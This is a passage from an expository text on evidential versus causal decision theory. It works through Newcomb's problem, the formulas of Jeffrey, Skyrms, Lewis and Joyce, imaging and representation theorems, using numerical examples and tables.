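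| | Take the bet | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 7.1 | 7 |
| Don't study | 2.1 | 3 |

The student does best to take the bet and study. The same is true at any price below 1, so the student's fair price for the bet is 1. If fair prices measure degrees of belief, the student is certain that they will study. But Levi thinks that an agent who is deliberating must regard every option as a serious possibility. If studying is the only serious possibility, the student has nothing to decide. The argument applies to any rational agent who prefers one act to another, so Levi concludes that agents shouldn't have probabilities of this kind for acts they are deciding about.

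Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, objects to this argument that a student who has doubts about studying may not want to buy the bet on its own, even if studying and taking the bet together would be best. Levi answers that the student controls both, so there is no room for such doubts. That seems right if the student has full control. Rabinowicz's better objection, which Spohn's argument also faced, is that a bet giving the student a reason to study can't measure how likely the student thought studying was beforehand.

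Even if Levi is right, the acts keep their values of 7 and 3 in Jeffrey's theory, since those values don't depend on how likely either act is. Levi accepts theories that work this way. But we would lose the 5, and with it the claim that studying is good news worth 2. We would also lose the 9.27 for passing, because it depends on how likely a student who passes is to have studied. Acts would then no longer share a scale with everything else.

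In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, Joyce (2002) defends assigning probabilities to one's own acts. He agrees that "I will probably do it, so I should" is bad reasoning, but he denies that these probabilities encourage it. They cancel out when the agent evaluates an act. If the agent's probability of studying is 0.5, V(study) is (0.40 × 9 − 0.10 × 1)/0.50 = 7. If it is 0.9, V(study) is (0.72 × 9 − 0.18 × 1)/0.90, also 7. Joyce thinks Levi's bets show only that such beliefs are hard to measure.

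Joyce goes further and argues that deliberation *requires* beliefs about what one will do. To see studying as under their control, students must believe that deciding to study will cause them to study. On his account, making a decision also partly consists in coming to believe that one has made it. As studying begins to look better, the student becomes more confident of deciding to study, until the student is certain and the decision is made. Joyce thinks that becoming more confident because an option looks better, which would normally be wishful thinking, is legitimate here because the belief makes itself true, so each increase in confidence provides evidence for itself.

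Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Levi and Joyce disagree mostly about words. Both think that an agent who is deciding can set aside ordinary evidence about what they are likely to do. Joyce calls the agent's growing commitment to an act a belief, while others would call it an intention. Even if the dispute is mostly verbal, Jeffrey's theory still needs a number for P(study). If that number measures an intention, the value of passing depends partly on what the student intends to do.

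For some agents, the probability of an act doesn't cancel out. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who enjoys defying predictions about himself, including his own. The more confident Bob is that he will study, the more he would enjoy not studying. The values of his worlds therefore change with the probability of the act, and it isn't obviously irrational for him to take that into account. Joyce's calculation works only if the agent doesn't care how predictable the act was.

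### Acts that the agent is certain not to do

V(X) involves dividing by the probability of X, so it is undefined when that probability is zero. Such propositions can't appear in Bolker's theorem either. If B has probability zero, "A or B" has the same value as A, but the averaging axiom requires "A or B" to rank strictly between A and B whenever the agent prefers A to B. Broome reports that Bolker left these propositions out of the ranking.

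Someone who is certain they will never steal gives theft a probability of zero, so theft has no V, however much they would hate to do it. The same problem can arise in ordinary decisions. Jeffrey thought of deliberation as a process in which the probability of one act rises towards 1. If it reaches 1, every act the agent has rejected no longer has a V.

One solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, rather than defining them by division. Jeffrey does this in a note to an example about a gene that promotes cancer. The chance of cancer given the gene is 0.2, he writes, even if the agent is certain she doesn't have the gene. Similarly, a student who is certain she will study can still believe that her chance of passing without study would be 0.3, so V(don't study) is still 3. The philosopher Frank Ramsey also thought we could have a degree of belief in one thing given a second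 without having a definite degree of belief in the second.

Another solution is to use the value that V approaches as the act's probability approaches zero. For the student, V(don't study) stays at 3 as the probability falls, so 3 is the natural choice. But Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a case in which this limit is a poor guide to what the rejected act would achieve. A friendly demon has predicted which of two acts an agent will do and has arranged a reward for that act only. The reward is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, and the agent is certain that the prediction is correct. However likely each act is, V is 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

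Suppose the agent settles on the first act anyway. V for the second act approaches 2, but by then the agent is certain that the demon predicted the first act, and switching would yield nothing. The 2 is the value of learning that one does the second act, which would include learning that the demon predicted it.

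## How do Skyrms and Lewis make the value of an act causal?

Skyrms and Lewis change one set of weights in Jeffrey's formula so that an act's value doesn't depend on what the act indicates but doesn't cause. They group the possibilities by the things the agent can't influence, calculate the act's value in each group, and average the results, weighting each group by a probability that is the same for every act.

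### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that prompted this work, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take just the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

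| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that the predictor has been right 90% of the time, about people who took one box and people who took both. If the agent cares only about money, Jeffrey's formula gives

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

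V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

An evidential theorist therefore takes one box. But the million is already there or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now will move it. If p is the agent's probability that it is there, then

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whether p is 0.01 or 0.99, so a causal theorist takes both.

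The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thought this was clearly the right choice. In a 1972 letter, published in 1980 as *Letter to David Lewis*, he wrote that "only an ostrich" would treat evidence for a good state as a reason to act when the act does nothing to bring about that state. He added that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet that the million isn't there. Taking one box would have changed the fair odds on that bet, but not whether the million was there.

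A medical example has the same structure as Newcomb's problem and is less far-fetched. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless, and that smokers get cancer more often only because a gene causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. In Armendt's version, enjoying a cigarette is worth 2 and cancer −1,000. The chance of cancer is 0.74 for someone who smokes and 0.26 for someone who refrains, so V is about −738 for smoking and −260 for refraining. But the chance is 0.845 for people with the gene and 0.155 for people without it, whether or not they smoke. Within each group, smoking is worth 1.8 more than refraining because of the pleasure. V favors refraining only because refraining is evidence that the agent lacks the gene.

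### What would happen if the agent did it

Stalnaker's letter proposed a new formula, which Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed into the first published causal theory:

U(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(if the agent did A, O would result) × V(O).

For each outcome, we multiply the probability that the act would lead to it by how good the outcome is, then add up the results. The value comes from the outcomes, so any effort the act takes has to be part of the outcome, as in Savage's theory.

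This formula differs from Jeffrey's in its weights. Jeffrey's uses the probability that the million is there *given* that the agent takes one box, which is 0.9. This one uses the probability that the million *would* be there if the agent took one box, which is only p, because taking the box wouldn't put it there.

In ordinary language, "if I had acted differently" can be read in two ways. Gallow points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that someone who has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor can say, with some truth, "If I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and I would be rich." The same person can also say, "If I had taken one box, it would still have been empty." Causal theorists need the second reading, which holds everything fixed except the choice and whatever it influences.

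The formula also requires that there always be a fact about what would happen. Gallow gives the example of someone who can pay $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Taking the bet would lose either $99 or $100, so nobody should take it. But suppose the coin is never tossed unless someone takes the bet, and there is no fact about how it would have landed. Then neither "If you took the bet, you would lose $99" nor "If you took the bet, you would lose $100" is true. Someone who is sure of this gives both statements a probability of 0, so the formula gives the bet a value of 0, the same as keeping the $100.

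### Factors outside the agent's influence

Skyrms avoids this problem by using chances. He starts from the fact that we can split Jeffrey's V by any set of circumstances K:

V(A) = the sum, over all K, of P(K | A) × V(A & K).

Armendt locates the trouble in the term P(K | A). In the smoking example, K is having or lacking the gene, and smoking raises the probability of having it without giving anyone the gene. Skyrms therefore replaces P(K | A) with the plain P(K). He also requires each K to be a full description of the factors that are outside the agent's influence and that affect what the act leads to. If we then split V(A & K) by the possible consequences C, we get the *K-expectation* of the act:

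U(A) = the sum, over all K, of P(K) × [the sum, over all C, of P(C | K & A) × V(C & K & A)].

The inner sum is the value the act would have in circumstances K. The outer sum averages those values, weighting each by how likely the circumstances are. The formula assigns value to a consequence together with the circumstances and the act.

The inner sum still uses an ordinary conditional probability, P(C | K & A). K already includes the other causes of C, so if the act makes C more likely given K, this should normally be because of what the act does. In the coin example, K includes that the coin is fair, so the chance of heads given K and the bet is 0.5, and the bet is worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5.

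Stalnaker had noticed that an agent may not know whether a correlation is causal. Skyrms's method can handle this by including the rival causal hypotheses in K. Suppose our student thinks it equally likely that studying raises the probability of passing from 0.3 to 0.8, or that it does nothing and conscientious students pass more often. Studying is better by 4 on the first hypothesis and worse by 1 on the second, so its overall advantage is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If both hypotheses predict the same correlation, the V of studying is still higher by 4.

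### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis's formula looks simpler:

U(A) = the sum, over all K, of P(K) × V(A & K).

Each K is now a *dependency hypothesis*. Lewis defines this as a maximally specific proposition about how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what the agent does now (quoted in Rabinowicz 2009, *Letters from Long Ago*). Exactly one such hypothesis is true in each world, and the agent can't influence which. The formula assigns a value to the act joined to each hypothesis, based on how good the act would be if that hypothesis were true, and averages these values using the hypotheses' probabilities.

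The columns of the student's second table were dependency hypotheses. "Would pass only by studying" specifies how passing depends on studying, but not whether the student studies. If the result depends partly on luck, a hypothesis can give chances instead, such as "The chance of passing would be 0.8 with study and 0.3 without."

Lewis has to include the act inside the value term. Suppose we used V(K) instead of V(A & K). The formula would become the sum of P(K) × V(K), which doesn't mention any act, so every act would get the same score. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or both. The million is then there with a probability of 0.5, and we get

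V(million there) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 1,000,100

V(box empty) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900.

The average is 500,500 whether the agent takes one box or both. This is Jeffrey's value for the certain proposition, which is how well the agent expects to do before knowing which act it will choose. To compare acts, we have to know what each would yield in the same circumstances, so we need V(one box & million there) and V(both boxes & million there) separately.

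Because the formula includes the act, V(A & K) is undefined if the agent is certain that A and K won't occur together. Someone who believed the predictor was infallible would give "both boxes and the million" a probability of zero, so the formula would give no answer. Lewis replied that a rational agent is never that certain, since absolute certainty would amount to a resolution never to change one's mind. V is defined as long as the probability is above zero, however small it is.

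### Choosing the right partition

A *partition* is a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Jeffrey's formula gives an act the same value whichever partition is used, but Lewis's can give different values for different partitions.

The difference is clearest when we group together worlds of equal value. Suppose the student cares only about passing, which is worth 10, while failing is worth 0. Then all worlds where the student passes are equally good, and so are all worlds where the student fails. If we wrongly use "pass" and "fail" as the K's in Lewis's formula, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, then studying and not studying are both worth 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 0 = 5.5. Any other act would also be worth 5.5, because once we know how good the world is, adding the act can't change its value.

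With the same partition, Jeffrey's formula gives 8 for studying and 3 for not studying. His weight, P(K | A), multiplied by the probability of a world given A and K, equals the probability of that world given A, however we choose the K's. The same isn't always true of P(K).

A poor choice of partition can also reverse Lewis's advice. The forum question *Decision theory and partition dependence* asks for a problem in which the partition changes what the agent should do and not just the expected utilities. Newcomb's problem is one. Suppose we use "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as the K's:

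| | Predictor right (0.9) | Predictor wrong (0.1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 900,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 101,000 |

Lewis's formula now gives the evidential theorist's numbers. But "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" aren't dependency hypotheses, because the agent has some control over which is true. If the million is in the box, taking one box makes the predictor right and taking both makes it wrong.

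The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the whole dispute in these terms. Evidential and causal theorists can use the same formula, with unconditional probabilities for the states, and disagree only about which states to allow. Evidential theorists require states whose probability is the same whatever the agent does, such as the predictor being right, while causal theorists require states that the agent can't influence, such as the million being there.

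The philosopher Ellery Eells complained that the agent must know a lot to do this, including which factors are outside its influence and which of those affect the results. Armendt replies by stating the conditions for a good partition in terms of the agent's own preferences. These include preferences *under a hypothesis*, such as wanting medical insurance supposing one will be in hospital. This differs from wanting to be in hospital supposing one has insurance, although both concern being in hospital with insurance.

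Armendt derives the K-expectation formula from preferences of this kind. He also derives a unique probability for every proposition, which Bolker's theorem couldn't provide. His derivation requires the agent to have preferences about lotteries over any propositions. Armendt grants that no human has such a rich set of preferences, and suggests that a rational person's preferences only need to fit into such a set. His reply shows that an agent's preferences can contain the causal information the formula needs, but the agent still needs causal beliefs.

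### When the formulas agree

The three causal formulas usually give the same answer. Suppose that there is always a fact about what each act would lead to, and that an outcome includes the act and everything else the agent cares about. Each dependency hypothesis is then a list with one entry per act, such as "pass if I study, fail if I don't". The probability that the student would pass by studying is the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses that include "pass if I study", which is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Gibbard and Harper's formula multiplies this 0.8 by 9, while Lewis's multiplies 0.3 and 0.5 by 9 separately and adds the results. Failing contributes 0.2 × −1 = −0.2 to each total, so both formulas give 7.

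Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas also work when the only facts are about chances. They described their K's differently because Skyrms distrusted statements about what would happen and preferred to list factors beyond the agent's influence. Gallow proves that the two formulas give the same result if one partition is a finer version of the other, each K together with an act determines the chances, and the agent's beliefs follow those chances.

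An agent who claims foreknowledge doesn't meet that last condition. Rabinowicz imagines someone who is certain that an act would give a good result a chance of 1/2, but who has a hunch that the result will occur. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs 0.6 and pays 1 if it lands heads, and the hunch makes the agent 90% confident of heads if they bet. Lewis's formula uses the agent's confidence, so the bet is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The philosopher Howard Sobel's rival causal theory uses the 50% chance of heads, so the bet is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Lewis had no firm view about such cases, which he found much more problematic than Newcomb's problem.

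Listwa (2018) argues in *The faulty signal problem* that because Lewis still conditions on the act within each dependency hypothesis, he shares the evidential theorist's view of the agent as someone who produces evidence. Listwa considers this a deeper fault in Lewis's theory.

Lewis's formula also has trouble if there is sometimes no fact even about the chances. Joyce's example is the chance that an extra child, whom you never have, would grow up to be a dentist. Nothing about the actual world seems to settle that chance. Lewis assumed that such chances always exist, though he admitted misgivings.

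### Can self-knowledge remove the correlation?

Evidential theorists defend their theory in two ways. Some accept that it recommends taking one box and think this is the right choice, because people who take one box win $900,000 on average with our predictor, while people who take both win $101,000. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational people, and that those who found only $1,000 had no chance of a million when they chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who knew in advance that they would face the problem should try to become disposed to take one box, since that could cause the predictor to put the million there. Causal theorists can accept this and still recommend both boxes to anyone whose choice has already been predicted.

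Eells instead argued that evidential theory, properly applied, recommends *both* boxes. He thought that whatever lets the predictor foresee a rational agent's choice must work through the agent's beliefs and desires, since these produce the choice. But the agent can learn its own beliefs and desires by reflection, and once it knows them, its choice provides no further evidence about the prediction. Suppose that, after reflecting, the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to the million being there, whichever act it chooses. V is then 700,000 for one box and 701,000 for both.

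Skyrms doubted that deliberation would get that far. We can see why from the gap between the probability of the million given one box and its probability given both. With a 90% accurate predictor, this gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One box has the higher V as long as the gap is more than 0.001, because a gap of 0.001 is worth 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000, the amount in the transparent box.

In Skyrms's model, the agent becomes more confident of choosing whichever act currently has the higher V. An undecided agent starts moving towards one box. As its confidence grows, the difference in V between the two acts shrinks, and they become equally good when its probability of taking both boxes falls to 0.001. The agent stops there, because if it became any surer of taking one box, taking both would look better and its confidence would fall back. Evidential theory would allow either act at that point, but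 causal theory rules out taking one box.

Huttegger (2023) thinks, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, that Skyrms's agent stops too early. Two acts can be equally good while the choice still carries information about the prediction, so the agent has reason to keep examining its beliefs and desires. Huttegger therefore lets the gap keep shrinking even when the acts are tied. The agent may lean towards one box at first, but once the gap falls below 0.001, taking both has the higher V. The agent then moves towards taking both and ends up certain that it will.

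Huttegger's result depends on the agent being able to discover everything about itself that the predictor used. He says such an agent acts "with integrity", meaning that its choice comes only from its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it accepts. He grants it isn't irrational for an agent to doubt that it acts this way. An agent who thinks the predictor knows more about its decision-making than it does may still take one box.

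With Newcomb's payoffs, a very small doubt is enough. A predictor who is right 50.05% of the time about both groups produces a gap of 0.001. So if the agent thinks that, even after it reflects, hidden influences would let someone predict its choice slightly better than that, evidential theory still favours one box.

Lewis had made a similar objection to Eells. He agreed that Newcomb's problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought a decision theory should also advise people who don't know exactly how strong their desires are. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of each theory, and that an agent needs access to its beliefs and desires to follow any theory. This is a reasonable way to compare ideals, but it doesn't help someone who knows their desires only roughly and still has to choose. Huttegger also notes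 that causal theorists with imperfect self-knowledge have a problem too, because they must also believe that something besides their reasons is affecting what they do.

### Betting on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential theory, offers a case that self-knowledge can't resolve. Gallow describes it as a choice between two bets on the same proposition:

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
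|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1 | −10 |
| Bet B | 10 | −1 |

The proposition is that the initial state of the universe and the actual laws of nature together entail that the agent takes bet A. Suppose the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic, meaning that they and the initial state settle everything that happens. The agent is then certain to win 1 by taking A and to lose 1 by taking B, so V is 1 for A and −1 for B. But the agent seems unable to influence the laws or the initial state, and B is better by 9 whether the proposition is true or false. Causal theory therefore seems to recommend B.

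*Causal Decision Theory is false* uses a case with the same payoffs and concludes that a theory is refuted if it ranks a certain loss above a certain win. Eells's argument doesn't help here, because taking A guarantees that the proposition is true however well the agent knows its own mind.

Causal theorists can respond by asking what would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. Some philosophers think the past would have been the same and a tiny miracle would have broken the actual laws just before the choice. On that view, the agent can't influence whether the proposition is true, and causal theory recommends B. Others think the laws would have held and the initial state would have differed in microscopic detail. On that view, whether the proposition is true depends on the choice, and Gallow shows that every version of causal theory recommends A.

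Gallow also defends people who take the first view and choose B in a closely related case. If they are confident that they will take B and that the payoffs are beyond their control, they should also be confident that B pays 9 more than A would have. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends causal theory against Ahmed's argument by comparing the laws of nature to a predictor, which makes the case more like Newcomb's. That may satisfy people who already take both boxes. But taking B is harder to accept than taking both boxes, because someone who takes both boxes still comes away with $1,000, while someone who takes B knows in advance that they will lose.

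## What does Joyce's theory add?

Skyrms's and Lewis's formulas give the right answer only if the agent first divides up the possibilities correctly. Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, proposes a general formula that avoids this problem and that evidential and causal theorists can both use. In terms of worlds, it is

value of A = the sum, over all worlds W, of P(W, supposing A) × V(W).

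P(W, supposing A) is the probability the agent gives to world W on the supposition that it does A. V(W) is the value of that world, as in Jeffrey's theory. Evidential and causal decision theorists differ only in how they suppose an act.

People suppose things in two ways. For example, a barometer reads low before a storm. If we suppose *indicatively* that it reads high, we add this to our beliefs and conclude that a storm is unlikely. If we suppose it *subjunctively*, we imagine a situation as close as possible to the actual one in which the barometer reads high. In that situation, someone has moved the needle and the storm is still coming.

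Evidential theorists suppose acts indicatively, so they use ordinary conditional probabilities. Causal theorists suppose acts subjunctively, and one way to represent this is *imaging*, a method Lewis devised.

### Imaging in Newcomb's problem

Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. If the agent cares only about money, we need just four worlds, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45.

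To condition on taking one box, we discard the two worlds where the agent takes both and scale up the other two in proportion, from 0.45 and 0.05 to 0.9 and 0.1. To image on taking one box, we move the probability of each world where the agent takes both to the nearest world where the agent takes one. The choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, so the nearest world has the same contents. The 0.05 from "both boxes, million there" moves to "one box, million there", and the 0.45 from "both boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty". Each one-box world ends up with 0.5.

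| | Probability | V | One box, conditioning | One box, imaging | Both boxes, conditioning | Both boxes, imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.45 | 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One box, empty | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, million there | 0.05 | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.45 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Value of the act** | | | 900,000 | 500,000 | 101,000 | 501,000 |

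Both methods use the same V column. With imaging, the million is there with probability 0.5 whichever act we suppose, so taking both boxes is better by exactly 1,000.

Imaging gives this result only if we choose the nearest worlds in the right way. Suppose the predictor's success mattered more to nearness than the contents of the box. The nearest one-box world to "both boxes, empty" would then be "one box, million there", since the predictor is right in both. Imaging would give 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, the same numbers the evidential theorist gets. Causal theorists therefore need a rule about nearness, and imaging doesn't provide one.

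The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives such a rule in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*. He treats worlds as equally near if they share the same history up to the act, and divides the probability among these worlds in proportion to how likely they already were. He shows that imaging then agrees with his *do-operator*, a method for calculating the effects of an intervention. The do-operator starts from a causal model, a set of equations describing what determines what, and replaces the equation that normally determines the act with one that sets the act directly.

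This means dividing the probability of each world where the agent does the act by the probability of the act given the history. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant history is whether the million is there. The agent takes one box with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. The two worlds where the agent takes one box have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, and dividing these by 0.9 and 0.1 respectively gives 0.5 each time, as before.

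Imaging also covers suppositions that the do-operator can't handle, such as "I do one of these two things". Pearl doubts that this is an advantage. He imagines a town where taxi drivers choose which of three restaurants to take their passengers to. One driver in ten always goes to the third restaurant. The others go to the first restaurant eight times in nine and to the second the rest of the time. A passenger's probabilities of ending up at the first, second and third restaurants are therefore 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

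If a passenger had asked for any restaurant except the first, conditioning would give the other two a probability of 0.5 each. Imaging that holds each driver's habits fixed would give the second restaurant 0.9, because nine drivers in ten never go to the third. But we don't know how drivers would behave with fewer choices, so either answer could be wrong. Pearl thinks it is better to give no answer until someone specifies how the drivers would choose.

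### Any partition will do

Once we have supposed an act, the worlds have ordinary probabilities again, so we can average over them as Jeffrey did. For any proposition X,

V(X, supposing A) = the sum, over all worlds W where X is true, of [P(W, supposing A) / P(X, supposing A)] × V(W).

With imaging, how we group the worlds no longer affects the result. Lewis's formula gave the evidential theorist's numbers when we grouped worlds by whether the predictor was right. We can now use the same grouping safely. If we suppose that the agent takes one box, the predictor has a 0.5 probability of being right, and the agent gets 1,000,000 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, for an average of 500,000. If we suppose that the agent takes both boxes, the agent gets 1,000 if the predictor is right and 1,001,000 if it is wrong, for an average of 501,000.

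The agent still needs causal beliefs, which in Lewis's theory determine how to divide up the possibilities and in imaging determine where the probability moves.

Joyce concludes that all value is a kind of news value, even for a causal theorist. For example, on the supposition that the agent takes both boxes, learning that the million is there would raise the value from 501,000 to 1,001,000, so it would be good news worth 500,000. On this view, evidential and causal theorists have the same account of value but disagree about which beliefs an agent should use to evaluate its acts.

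### When there is no fact about the chances

Sobel and Joyce allow imaging to spread a world's probability over several others. In the example of the fair coin that is tossed only if someone bets, imaging moves half the probability of each world without a bet to worlds where the coin lands heads, and half to worlds where it lands tails. Gallow shows that this gives the same results as Lewis's formula if there is always a fact about what the chances would be and the agent's beliefs follow those chances.

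Joyce doubts that there is always such a fact because of the extra child who might become a dentist. A dependency hypothesis has to include the chance that she would become a dentist, but there may be no such chance to include. With imaging, the parents can still have a degree of belief that she would become a dentist, supposing they have her, and it doesn't have to be an estimate of an objective chance.

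Joyce does set limits on this degree of belief, which Gallow states precisely. Suppose a parent is 60% confident that the chance would be 0.01 and 40% confident that no such chance exists. The probability that the child would become a dentist must then be at least 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The probability that she wouldn't must be at least 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594, so the probability that she would can't exceed 0.406. Parents who are certain that no such chance exists may choose any probability from 0 to 1, and the formula's answer depends on their choice. Gallow suggests one way to stay within the limits: divide the probability among the worlds that might result according to how likely the agent already thought they were.

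Sobel's own definition has a separate problem. He counted a world as the result of an act only if the world was already actual and would remain so, or would be a *causal consequence* of the act. Schwarz points out in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* that much of a world's history happens before the act, so it is hard to see how an entire world could be a consequence of the act. If no world can be, the formula counts only worlds where the agent actually does the act, weighted by their original probabilities.

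Suppose someone can take either $1 or $0.50 and is 10% likely to take the dollar. Taking the dollar scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and taking the fifty cents scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the worse option scores higher. Schwarz thinks Sobel can't have meant this. But if the causal requirement excludes any worlds that would otherwise count, the probabilities add up to less than 1, which pushes the act's value towards zero. Imaging avoids this because it moves probability between worlds, so the total stays at 1.

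### What Joyce's theorem proves

Bolker's theorem gave Jeffrey's formula a foundation in an agent's preferences, and causal theorists wanted something similar. Gibbard built a foundation on Savage's theorem, but he had to accept Savage's constant acts. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) extends Bolker's theorem instead.

Joyce starts with two rankings of propositions, one by how likely they are and one by how desirable they are. Each proposition is ranked under a supposition. For example, a student may consider passing more likely supposing they study than supposing they don't. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may consider finding the million more desirable supposing it takes both boxes than supposing it takes one. The suppositions must include every available act.

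Several of the axioms extend familiar requirements to suppositions. When the agent supposes something, it must treat it as certain, and supposing something it is already certain of must change nothing. Under each supposition, its beliefs must obey the laws of probability and its preferences must obey conditions like Bolker's. The rankings must also be complete and free of cycles across suppositions, though Joyce would eventually like to drop completeness.

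Another axiom requires the agent to consider a complete outcome equally good no matter what it supposes. Supposing an act can therefore change how likely an outcome is, but not how good it is.

Joyce proves from these axioms that exactly one probability function fits the agent's rankings, along with a value function that is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. The value of a proposition under a supposition is always the average given by the formula above.

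The proof begins by constructing a separate scale of value for each supposition. These scales may have different zeros and units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. To convert one into another, we need two points where the agent is indifferent between something under one supposition and something under the other. Suppose we measure value in dollars for taking one box, but for taking both boxes we set the empty box at 0 and the million at 1,000. An agent who cares only about money will be indifferent

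- between the empty box, supposing it takes both, and a 0.001 chance of the million, supposing it takes one;
- between a 0.999 chance of the million, supposing it takes both, and the million for certain, supposing it takes one.

On the scale for both boxes, 0 corresponds to $1,000 and 999 to $1,000,000, so each unit is worth $999,000/999 = $1,000. The million, supposing the agent takes both boxes, is at 1,000 on that scale, so it is worth 1,000 × $1,000 + $1,000 = $1,001,000, as it should be.

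The ranking of likelihoods closes the gap in Bolker's theorem. Earlier, two sets of figures fitted the same student's preferences, one with a 50% chance that the student studies and the other with a 60% chance. If the student considers studying and not studying equally likely, only the 50% set fits. In that set, the effort of studying lowers utility by 1 whether the student passes or fails, which the preferences alone couldn't show.

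This solution won't satisfy anyone who wants to derive an agent's beliefs entirely from its preferences, because Joyce takes some of those beliefs as given. He thinks it was a mistake to try to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire.

The theorem doesn't determine whether to suppose acts by conditioning or by imaging. Evidential theorists can add an axiom that makes the likelihood ranking follow conditional probabilities, and causal theorists can add axioms that make it follow the agent's causal beliefs. The theorem therefore can't settle how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem. But it removes the argument that evidential theory is preferable because only it has a satisfactory foundation.

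Joyce's theorem also helps evidential theorists, because it covers acts that the agent is certain not to do, for which Jeffrey's V was undefined. Someone who is certain that they will take both boxes can still say that taking only one would be better news, and can compare acts they have already rejected.

### Valuing an act given a condition

Another way to build a foundation starts with *conditional utility*, which is how much an agent wants something given some condition. The philosopher Paul Weirich argued in 1980 that decision theory needs conditional utility, and he understood it as how much the agent wants the thing while supposing indicatively that the condition holds. This differs from how much the agent wants the thing and the condition together, which also depends on how much the agent likes the condition.

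Armendt based his foundation for Skyrms's theory on preferences of this kind. His example of insurance and hospital showed that such preferences aren't preferences for conjunctions.

To see why, suppose being in hospital is worth −20 with insurance and −100 without it, and staying well is worth −1 with insurance and 0 without it. Given that someone is in hospital, being insured is 80 better than being uninsured. Given that they are insured, being in hospital is 19 worse than staying well. The conjunction of being insured and in hospital is worth −20 either way, so its value alone doesn't capture the difference.

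Lewis can still use the value of a conjunction, V(A & K), because he compares acts under the same hypothesis. Armendt accepts that conjunctions may be adequate for such comparisons. For example, if someone is in hospital, values of −20 with insurance and −100 without it rank the options correctly. Armendt needs something else because he also compares preferences under different conditions. Joyce compares them too, but his axioms support Lewis's view here. If someone cares only about health and insurance, "insured and in hospital" is a complete outcome, so it must be equally good whichever part of it we suppose.

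In Armendt's theory, the value of an act is

U(A) = the sum, over all conditions B in a partition, of P(B) × U(A, given B).

The agent can even evaluate an act given that it does that act, or given that it doesn't. Armendt defends this by pointing out that he can wish Pegasus were alive while assuming that Pegasus never lived. In our version of Newcomb's problem, the values are:

| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both boxes |
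|---|---|---|
| No hypothesis | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Given that the agent takes one box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Given that the agent takes both boxes | 100,000 | 101,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 in every row. The evidential theorist's 900,000 and 101,000 are both in the table, but in different rows, so comparing them means changing the hypothesis along with the act.

Armendt uses this idea to test whether a partition is suitable for Skyrms's formula. If we suppose that the million is there, taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000, and also supposing that the agent takes both doesn't change that value. A partition by the contents of the box therefore passes the test. If we suppose only that the predictor is right, taking both boxes is worth 501,000. But if we also suppose that the agent takes both, the box must be empty and the value falls to 1,000, so a partition by whether the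 predictor is right fails the test.

Joyce finds this suggestive, but he doesn't see how such indifference reflects facts about causes. He objects more strongly to an assumption that Armendt takes from Fishburn, that for any two incompatible hypotheses, the agent must like something better under the first than under the second. Joyce doubts that there is any act one would rather do if an asteroid were about to destroy all life than if the world were about to enjoy a thousand years of peace.

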